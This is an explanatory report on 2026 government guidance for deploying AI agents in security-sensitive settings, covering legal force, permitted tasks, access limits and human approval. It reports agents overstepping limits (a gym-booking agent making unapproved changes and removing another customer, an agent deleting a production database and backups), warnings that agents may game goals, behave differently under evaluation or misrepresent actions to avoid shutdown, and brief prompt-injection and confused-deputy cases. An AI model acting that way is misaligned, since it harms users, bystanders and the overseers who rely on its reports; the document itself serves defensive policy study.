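# Government red lines and guidance on deploying AI agents in security-sensitive settings

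## What the agencies mean by an agent, and how binding their words are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools without a person directing each step. Companies, public bodies and armed forces have begun to use agents where a mistake could cut off power or expose secrets, and governments have started to publish rules for them. Some rules list the tasks an agent may do or the systems it may reach, and others require a person to approve certain actions first. A few set red lines, which are uses or kinds of access that a government prohibits altogether.

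Most of these red lines are in voluntary guidance, which an organisation can ignore without breaking any law. Much of it comes from the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the Five Eyes agencies after the countries' intelligence alliance. Their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, includes a working description of an agent.

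### The parts of an agent

The agencies describe an agent as a system built around a language model, which interprets the situation and picks the next action. The model is connected to external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. In one of the agencies' examples, the goal is to "minimise downtime for this server". A designer sets a trigger, the condition on which the agent starts work. The planning workflow breaks the goal into steps, and the model chooses a tool for each step, such as a program that restarts a service. The tool's result then goes into the model's context window, the text the model reads before it produces its next output, along with anything the agent has stored in memory or fetched from a database or the web. The cycle repeats until the agent meets the goal or something stops it. Permissions determine which tools, users and systems the agent can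 interact with, and some agents can also create sub-agents and give them parts of the task.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only returns text, so a wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it. An agent acts on its own output. The agencies warn that an agent tasked with keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require reboots. In another of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches, and an insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs that the insider had no right to delete.

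Each added part also gives an attacker another way in, and an error at one step can carry through all the later ones, sometimes faster than people can monitor. Agents still run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to protect them within existing cyber security frameworks rather than treat them as a separate discipline.

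Two ideas from those frameworks and from recent work on AI security recur throughout the official documents. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in an agent's input and that the agent treats as an instruction. An attacker might hide a command in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware. Filtering inputs helps, but the agencies say it only partly protects against common attacks. Least privilege means giving a user or an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it, which limits the damage when a filter fails. A calendar assistant violates this principle if it can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

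Three terms describe security-sensitive settings. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a country's safety, economy or security, such as power, water and payments. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as the pumps in a water plant. Under United States law, a national security system is a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar purposes. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, described these systems in 2022 as networks that "contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence activities".

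### Who can give orders, and to whom

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, is best known for its advice, but it can also issue binding orders. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* provides for these orders, called binding operational directives, and defines one as "a compulsory direction to an agency". It excludes national security systems from the directives. According to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*, certain civilian executive branch agencies must follow them.

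A June 2026 directive shows the limits of that power. BOD 26-04 (covered in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*) tells civilian agencies to rank software updates by risk. It is not about AI agents, although CISA cited AI's effect on the number of known vulnerabilities as one reason for issuing it. The directive does not directly apply to contractors. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that CISA instead told agencies to review their contracts with the firms that support or operate their systems. CISA only encouraged military organisations and private owners of critical infrastructure to follow the directive. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official said, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications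 professionals.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has authority over national security systems, which CISA cannot direct. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, issued in June 2026, sets out the role of the NSA's director as National Manager for those systems. The director can issue emergency directives and set technical standards, according to New Kerala's *Trump Memo Expands NSA Role in Defending US Government Cyber Networks* (2026). The memorandum also restructured the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* (2026) reports that the committee can now issue binding directives to all operators of such systems. Neither power covers a private bank or a hospital, so the NSA's guidance for industry is advisory.

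The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, works mainly through standards and measurement. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides, states that NIST and other agencies "regularly produce voluntary guidelines for private actors". NIST houses the government's main contact point for AI companies, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks as developing security guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The list includes no power to compel a developer to submit a model or hold one back.

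CAISSI is also small, receiving $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It still produces guidance. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent takes uninstructed action that undermines its operator's controls, ExecutiveGov reported. A significant breach of this kind is called a control incident.

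The other four agencies that wrote the joint guidance are the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), through its Australian Cyber Security Centre; the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security; and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Each is, or is part of, its country's signals intelligence service. They do not use any powers they may have at home in this document. Its disclaimer describes the contents as general material rather than legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

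### Why American documents now say "super intelligence"

The centre's name reflects a recent change in official terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reprinted in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies need not rewrite older regulations or contracts, so both sets of terms will remain in use.

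Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it. The order instead uses the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which has no such threshold. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. An American agency that refers to an "SI control incident" is therefore not claiming that the system was smarter than people.

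The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Until Congress does so, little changes in substance. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes Marine Corps instructions that leave the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use unchanged.

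### Legal force and strength of wording

Official documents on agents carry four degrees of legal force. A statute, meaning a law passed by a legislature, binds whomever it names. A statute that contains no rule about agents can still matter if it makes another body's orders binding, as Title 44 does.

Binding orders to officials come from someone with authority over them. They include executive orders, CISA's directives, and the presidential memorandum on AI in national security described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Such an order may change what a company can sell to the government, but it does not by itself regulate the company's other customers.

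Technical guidance, such as the joint guidance and the October practices, sets out what specialists consider good practice. Its authority rests on their expertise, and no one is required to follow it.

A political declaration records what leaders or companies say they will do. On the day he signed the order on terminology, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most capable ones, to adopt internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the accord's text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The firm adds that a signatory could still face legal action for deceptive practices if it broke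 its public promise.

A document can forbid something, advise against it, allow it on conditions or encourage it, whatever its legal force. The table gives an official example of each.

| Wording | Official example | Legal force | Text from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the older terms | Binding order to federal officials | Hindustan Times |
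| Advised against | "never granting it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems" | Technical guidance | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Allowed on conditions | No autonomous high-impact actions "without prior human approval" | Technical guidance | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Encouraged | CISA "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions" | Advice to everyone outside the civilian agencies | Inside Privacy |

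A high-impact action, such as deleting critical records, is one where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. Human approval means a person must agree before the agent takes a given action. Human oversight is broader and also includes watching the agent work and reviewing the results later.

The word "never" in the table expresses a recommendation, not a prohibition. The agencies recommend adopting agents with security in mind and never giving them unrestricted access. A private company that gives an agent unrestricted access to its files has ignored serious advice from six agencies, but it has not broken a rule of theirs. The same applies to the line telling organisations to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges", which appears under the heading "Recommended best practices".

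Under the order on terminology, agencies "shall use" the new term, so an official who writes "AI" in a new policy paper has departed from a presidential instruction. That instruction has more legal force than the warning about critical systems, although it matters far less. Orders about security also use "shall". Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 says that the Committee on National Security Systems "shall prioritize" cyber defence within 30 days (Federal Register, 2026). Unlike the joint guidance, that sentence has a named recipient and a deadline.

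Even a directive that says "shall" has limited force. The order on terminology applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and it gives no outsider a right to enforce it in court. Arnold & Porter also point out that it contains no penalty. A later president can withdraw an order without a vote in Congress. For example, the White House says the June 2026 memorandum on national security rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's NSM-25, which set rules on military AI.

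## Which tasks the Five Eyes agencies allow agents to do

On 1 May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which contains their main advice on which tasks to give an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its five partner agencies wrote it for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its practical advice is for developers, vendors and operators of agents.

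Two recommendations in the introduction matter most for permitted uses. The agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and they write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

An organisation can follow the limit on tasks and ignore the limit on access, or the reverse. A company that lets its travel-booking agent log in to the whole finance system has chosen a modest task but given the agent far too much access. A ministry that has an agent decide who gets a security clearance has gone beyond the task limit, even if the agent can open only one folder.

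The agencies describe suitable work as repetitive, well-defined and low-risk. They set no threshold for low risk, such as a sum of money or a class of data, so each organisation has to set its own.

The agencies also want organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Cutting back or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. For example, an agent could compile a weekly report that hardly anyone reads, but it would need login credentials and access to the underlying records, and someone would have to monitor it. Dropping the report would avoid all of this. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated the advice in a blog post that New Business reprinted, adding that an organisation could simplify the process or automate it in a lower-risk way. For some tasks, an ordinary script that runs the same steps every time would be enough.

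### Five families of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five families and illustrate each with an invented case.

Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. In the agencies' example, an organisation has an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. In the logs, these actions look like those of a trusted agent using its permissions, which delays detection.

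Security specialists call this pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them, a confused deputy. The attacker got in through a low-risk tool, and the damage came from what that tool was connected to. An attacker can also steal an agent's identity if the organisation never changes the agent's secret key or shares one key among several agents. Detection software flags unusual behaviour, so it may mistake an intruder with a genuine key for the agent until something clearly goes wrong.

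Design and configuration risks are already present when the system goes live. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that sorts requests and looks up account details. Its owner adds a scheduling component from another company without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on permission decisions stored at start-up, even for account functions that should require a new check each time. Because the owner also failed to isolate the agent from other agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

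Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not expect. It may satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose, as when it switches off security updates to keep a server running. Researchers call this specification gaming. The agencies also warn that agents may act differently under evaluation, misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, or conceal security flaws they have found. Tests are therefore weaker evidence that a task is safe to hand over, because an agent that behaves well in a test may not do so in live work.

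Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' scenario, one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the work. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Parts of the system fail, and some agents start to produce false output that others accept as true. An agent then picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data. No single bug causes this outcome. Attackers can also publish a tool with a name similar to that of a legitimate one, and agents tend to favor tools with persuasive descriptions.

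Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. For example, several agents might each handle a narrow part of approving payments, and the wrong payment goes out. The logs are scattered across the agents, and the reasoning behind each step is hard to follow. Running the request again may not reproduce the error, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Some tools also act outside what the organisation monitors.

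Any of the five families of risk can turn a routine task into a serious incident, because the danger depends on the agent's access, connections and behaviour as much as on the importance of the work. This makes it harder than it first appears to judge whether a task is low-risk.

### Mission-critical systems and low-risk tasks

The joint guidance is not entirely consistent about which tasks agents should do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners open by observing that agents increasingly work across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities", but on the same page they limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Later they recommend that organisations require both a person's approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. An organisation that kept strictly to low-risk tasks would seem to have little need for that advice.

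One explanation is that a low-risk task can contain a risky step. An agent that sorts an IT department's support requests does routine work, but one request might call for a system reset. This would explain why the agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's *actions* by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of high-impact actions are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, all of which can come up in ordinary administration. They also want controls to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". On this reading, human approval is meant to stop an agent from taking a dangerous step during a low-risk task.

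Other passages are difficult to explain this way. Under the heading "Isolation", the agencies recommend that organisations "separate high-risk agents into distinct domains". This describes the whole agent as high-risk, not just one step in its work. They may mean an agent with a simple task but dangerous access. But they also recommend testing whether agents can evade security measures, "particularly in sensitive or high-impact systems", so they expect some organisations to run agents in such systems.

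The guidance suggests that the agencies tacitly accept riskier uses. In their conclusion they advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow. They recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen its scope. They forbid agents only from progressing *autonomously* into higher-risk activities, which leaves room for a person to authorise it.

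The work in the procurement example, approving payments and altering contracts, would also be hard to describe as low-risk. The agencies blame the loss on excessive permissions, implicit trust and weak identity controls, and do not object to the choice of task.

However, the agencies never state that a high-risk task is acceptable, and they give no end date for limiting agents to "only" low-risk tasks. An organisation could widen an agent's scope in phases and still give it only low-risk work. The remark about mission-critical capabilities describes what organisations already do, and advice on making those deployments safer is not necessarily an endorsement.

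Overall, the wording best fits a temporary limit that the agencies expect organisations to relax as evidence builds up. They ask for particular caution "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". The risky-step explanation accounts for most of the approval rules, but not for high-risk agents or the advice to begin with low-risk tasks. The guidance contains no sentence permitting organisations to use agents for sensitive work today, but it gives a good deal of advice on how to do so.

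### How the national versions differ

The agencies issued one joint text but presented it to their own audiences in different words. On 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) posted a short announcement on its website and CISA (2026) sent one in an email bulletin. CISA also issued a press release, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. The NSA (2026) had announced the guidance a day earlier. In July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).

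| Document | Advice on access | Advice on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, joint guidance | Never broad or unrestricted | Only low-risk and non-sensitive; the conclusion has "beginning with" |
| Australian Signals Directorate, announcement | Strict privilege controls | Deploy incrementally and limit to low-risk tasks |
| CISA, bulletin | Not broad or unrestricted | No limit mentioned |
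| CISA press release in HSToday | Avoid broad or unrestricted | "Begin with" low-risk and non-sensitive uses |
| NSA, announcement | Warning about agents with too many privileges | Deploy incrementally; no low-risk limit mentioned |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, July edition | Never broad or unrestricted | Only low-risk and non-sensitive |
| UK NCSC blog post in New Business | Never unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems | Only low-risk; start with pilots, then expand |

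The largest difference is that the Australian announcement uses "only" where CISA's press release uses "begin with". A company that reads CISA's press release may reasonably conclude that it can start with low-risk tasks and move on to sensitive work later, whereas the Australian announcement advises companies to stay with low-risk tasks. CISA's wording is close to the joint guidance's conclusion, but its press release leaves out the stricter sentence from the guidance's introduction.

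Press coverage split the same way. MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption* described low-risk settings as a place to learn before using agents in more critical applications. TechInformed likewise reported that organisations should start with low-risk tasks before giving agents more autonomy. In the Netherlands, Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* instead described the joint guidance as a warning against using agents for sensitive tasks.

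The NSA's omission matters because its announcement is aimed at the defence sector, where much of the work is sensitive. It encourages defence organisations to adopt the guidance's security measures, but someone who reads only the announcement would not know that the agencies had recommended keeping agents away from sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's May announcement, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, also leaves out the task limit and concentrates on layered defences and access controls.

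Canada's July edition keeps both limits but changes the tone slightly. The Australian text recommends adopting agents "with security in mind, assessing" their use, while the Canadian text recommends adopting them "cautiously by carefully assessing" it. The Canadian definition of an agent is also a little narrower. It covers only systems that rely on a large language model, whereas the Australian definition covers systems that rely on an AI model, "such as" a large language model. Neither change affects which tasks the agencies recommend. The date is more significant, because the Canadian centre kept the word "only" almost three months after the joint release. New Zealand's centre links to the Australian Signals Directorate text and adds no rule of its own.

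The British blog post combines the two approaches. The NCSC tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and also to run tightly bounded pilots and "build confidence in the system before you expand the scope". Its access limit is narrower than the joint one because it omits the word "broad" and covers only sensitive data and critical systems. Whatever the task, the NCSC says an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

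The NCSC went further on 20 August, when it published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models and agents acted without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice is mainly for organisations that expect their agents to work with significant autonomy. These organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept. Agents range from those that only make suggestions or do tightly constrained, low-risk tasks to those that make decisions in live systems with little or no human intervention.

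The NCSC does not rule out more autonomous agents. It recommends extra safeguards where a failure would do more harm than the organisation can tolerate, and human oversight together with technical controls for higher-risk uses. It also advises organisations to identify "red lines" that their agents must not cross. These are limits that an operator sets for its own system, not government prohibitions.

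Within four months of signing a text that recommends only low-risk tasks, one of the six agencies was openly advising organisations on higher-risk ones. This supports the view that the agencies meant the task limit as a starting position, but it is weaker evidence about the five that did not write the August advice.

### A gym booking that went too far

Australia's next public statement on the rule concerned a minor incident. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant trying to book gym classes for its user had made unapproved changes in the booking system and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice citing the incident as an example of the behaviour risks in the joint guidance, because the agent had completed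 the task in a way the user had not intended or explicitly approved.

Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, and the user would have had no reason to think the joint guidance advised against it. Yet one step in the task harmed a stranger. The case fits the idea that a low-risk task can contain a risky step, and it shows that choosing a low-risk task gives little protection by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate recommended keeping a person involved to review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or may affect other users. It did not suggest that people stop using agents to make bookings.

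ASD had written the May announcement for government and large organisations, but the notice also extended the rule to individuals, families and small businesses. It advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and avoid granting them broad access "or decision-making authority". The last phrase goes beyond the joint guidance. Taken literally, it would rule out agents altogether, because the agencies define an agent partly by its ability to make decisions. ASD probably means that people should not let an agent make consequential decisions without asking, but it does not explain how to tell these from ordinary ones.

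In the same notice, ASD warned organisations with online services that agents may find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. It advised software developers to scan their products for flaws and require proper user authentication. A gym, for example, can prevent one customer's account from changing another's place in the queue, even though it cannot control which agents its customers use.

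### Is the rule too vague or too cautious?

If a harmless-looking task can go wrong, as in the gym case, an organisation needs a way to tell which tasks are low-risk. The agencies provide only an outline of one, so two companies could assess the same agent, reach opposite conclusions and both believe they had followed the advice.

The agencies ask organisations to assess the impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action instead of working from a fixed list, presumably because risk depends on the setting and the organisation running a system is best placed to judge it. Restarting a server, for example, may be harmless in a test laboratory and dangerous in a hospital. But such an assessment depends on reliable tests, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that many methods for evaluating agents are still developing and only partly reflect real conditions,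 with gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation could therefore carry out the assessment in good faith and still classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, raised a similar problem with automated cyber defence. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he called for more research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. The NCSC has developed a framework for estimating the risk of a defensive action. The lowest-risk actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system directly.

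Chismon's examples show how much proof he has in mind. An organisation might use AI to analyse its traffic logs and confirm that it knows every route its clients use to connect, so that it could close an unused route without cutting anyone off. It might also use AI to reverse-engineer a program and show exactly which network connections the program could ever make. In both cases the action becomes low-risk because the organisation has evidence about the system, however it labelled the task beforehand.

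Others may find the rule too cautious. The agencies say agents are distinctive because they can pursue goals whose steps nobody has spelled out. Yet they recommend agents for well-defined tasks, the tasks that an ordinary script is most likely to handle just as well. An organisation that follows the advice closely gives up much of the reason for buying an agent.

The rule also puts cyber defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers do not have to follow it. Chismon described it as an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while autonomous defence might struggle to keep up. Attackers can accept a higher risk of breaking things than defenders can. The British government itself plans a national system of defensive agents, called Cyber Shield.

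Some in the software industry would decide case by case how much autonomy to give an agent, instead of limiting which tasks it can do. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx welcomed the NCSC's August advice for addressing "how much autonomy a given use case actually earns". Under this approach, an organisation could give an agent sensitive work once it had the right controls. Checkmarx builds agents, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the NCSC's own interim advice is close to it.

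In the joint guidance, the agencies ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains until the field matures, but they do not oppose adoption. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, Britain's NCSC expects significant benefits where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk". The Australian Signals Directorate added in its August notice that defenders can use AI to support analysis, prioritisation and defensive decisions.

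The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, the post that ITPro reported on, starts from the premise that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. Chismon wants defenders to work out which constraints they face and automate the actions they can show to be safe. He expects this to take time and research, and warns organisations not to wait for it before improving their security by traditional means.

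## Limits on access and the need for human approval

An organisation that has chosen a low-risk task must still decide what the agent can access and which of its actions a person must approve first. The joint guidance of May 2026 covers both at length, but spreads the advice over chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. An operator who followed all of it would introduce an agent in roughly five steps.

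### Admitting an agent step by step

A company that wants an agent to handle IT help desk requests, such as forgotten passwords, would first give the agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, the security term for anything that can log in and hold rights. The agent would get its own cryptographic keys or certificates, which let other systems check which agent is calling them. The company would also keep a registry of approved agents, tie each one to a role, and refuse access to any agent or key not on the list. Comparing the registry with the agents running would expose a forgotten test agent or a sub-agent that nobody approved.

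Britain's NCSC gave similar advice in August. Turner reports that it also wants an agent's identity to be distinct from those of human users. If the help-desk agent used a technician's login, an investigator could not tell from the logs whether the agent or the technician had reset an account.

The help-desk agent needs to reset ordinary staff passwords, but it doesn't need access to administrators' accounts or the payroll. The agencies would limit its permissions to only the resources, operations and times that the task needs, and replace permanent keys with credentials that expire when the task is complete. For high-impact or privileged actions, the agent would request a credential just before using it. A central service would check the agent's identity and permissions at every request. This would prevent the error in the agencies' customer support scenario, where an agent kept relying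 on permission decisions made at start-up.

The NCSC suggests keeping some credentials away from the agent. A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the outside system, can add the credential to outgoing requests instead. An attacker who takes control of the agent then cannot make it reveal the credential, but may still be able to send requests through the proxy. The NCSC also recommends blocking all network connections by default and allowing only those the agent requires. Its four-level scale for network restrictions ranges from unrestricted access to no external network access, with the model running on the organisation's own machines.

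In the third step, the company rates the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Resetting the wrong person's password causes a few minutes' annoyance and is easy to fix. Deleting the wrong person's account might destroy years of email, so it deserves stricter control even if the agent rarely makes that mistake. The agencies set no scale for any of the three factors and do not explain how to weigh a likely small error against an unlikely large one.

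These ratings determine the fourth step, approval. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. For high-stakes actions, they recommend approval by a person as well. Several agents may be a weak check if they run on the same model and share its mistakes, and the agencies warn that agents can accept one another's false output as true. The agencies also suggest having a secondary agent compare each new task with the organisation's policy before work begins.

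The last step is to widen the agent's autonomy in stages. The company might let the agent draft password resets for technicians to carry out, then let it reset ordinary accounts itself, and only later let it create new ones. The continuous evaluation the agencies recommend should also show when to withdraw access after failures. The NCSC suggests that organisations might first run experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, and move to nights and weekends once the controls prove effective. None of the agencies states how many weeks without an error, or what error rate, would justify the next stage.

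### Three rules that leave little to judgement

Most of these steps depend on the operator's own assessment of risk. Three recommendations are much firmer, although they are not binding either.

The first is that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Suppose the company judges its help-desk agent by how quickly it closes requests. If the agent could also choose which requests to refer to a technician, it could improve its score by referring fewer. An outsider could exploit the same freedom with a prompt injection that describes a dangerous action as routine.

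The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers, which seems to give agents some say in when approval is needed. This is compatible with letting the operator set the approval requirements if agents can request extra approval but can't skip any that the operator requires.

The second rule prohibits agents from changing their own privileges. Its full wording is less clear, because the agencies add "or initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is a record of who gave a permission to whom. Read literally, the rule could allow an agent to raise its own privileges if it set a timer and kept a record. The qualification makes more sense if it applies only to delegation, since an agent that hands part of its task to another agent may have to give it some access for a limited time. This stricter reading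 also fits the rest of the guidance, in which a separate service decides what an agent can do.

The third rule is that requests to delete logs or audit records go into quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved them. In the agencies' scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. Under this rule, the patch could go ahead while the deletion waited. The agencies would also run agents in isolated environments that stop them from writing to the logs. This protects the logs better than quarantine because it still works if a hurried reviewer approves a deletion. The NCSC likewise wants organisations to make logs immutable where possible, so that investigators can trust them.

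In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides a software platform for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the agent responded by deleting an entire production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm. The joint guidance lists the deletion of critical records among the actions that should wait for a person's approval. Separate access rights for the backups would also have limited the loss.

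### What approval costs

Human approval takes staff time, and the agencies do not estimate how much. The following figures are invented to illustrate how that time changes with the number of actions that need approval.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, and the operator requires human approval for 4% of them. If a reviewer needs six minutes to understand and decide each request, the 40 requests take four hours a day. The operator finds this too expensive and cuts the share requiring approval to 1%.

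| | 4% need approval | 1% need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed each day | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewer's time each day | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Actions without review each day | 960 | 990 |

Each day, the change saves three hours and leaves 30 more actions unreviewed. If one in 500 of those actions is wrong and the agent works every day, the operator should expect about 22 extra errors a year (30 × 365 ÷ 500).

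The operator saves 1,095 hours of review a year, or about 50 hours for each error that gets through. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors cause. Fifty hours of review is easily justified if it prevents the loss of a customer database, but not if it only prevents a mistaken password reset. The agencies therefore link approval to impact and reversibility instead of asking for approval of a fixed share of actions.

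The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would have caught all 22 errors. If the reviewer catches only half, the operator has been spending 100 hours for each error prevented. The calculation further assumes that errors occur at random. An attacker who can influence the agent will look for harmful actions just below the approval threshold, so the 30 newly exempt actions may be riskier than the average suggests.

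### How well people review an agent's requests

Recent research suggests that reviewers may miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 44 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with planted errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Someone working through 40 requests a day may do worse than these doctors, who knew the subject and had only six cases, although diagnosing a patient is a different job from approving a system reset.

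The design of the approval screen may matter too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, tested 2,784 people on an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged were less engaged and more inclined to accept wrong suggestions. Approval systems often also make disagreeing more work, since approving takes one click while refusing means explaining the problem or doing the work by hand.

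There is less evidence from agents in everyday use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. The percentage alone doesn't establish whether users approved requests carelessly or the requests were mostly reasonable. Anthropic responded by having a second model screen actions in place of some human approvals. In the company's own tests, that model let through about 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A secondary agent of the kind the Five Eyes agencies recommend can therefore reduce the reviewer's workload, but it can also miss actions that should be blocked.

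In its advice on using AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate lists "oversight fatigue" and overreliance on AI among the risks. It suggests asking vendors how their products prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and it wants features that encourage analysts to question a recommendation.

One incident supports the case for human review. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, writes that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage when a test went wrong. ICAEW adds that human vigilance becomes more important than technical barriers as agents become more capable. The trial with doctors is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because one success does not show how often reviewers miss something. In its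 August advice, the NCSC asks for both human oversight and technical controls.

The NCSC also distinguishes between kinds of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without review. As Turner describes the British advice, the choice should depend on the likely consequences of a failure. The joint guidance is stricter about high-impact actions, which a person should approve beforehand. Watching takes less work than approving, but it protects only against harm that unfolds slowly enough for someone to stop it.

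### How often prompt injection succeeds

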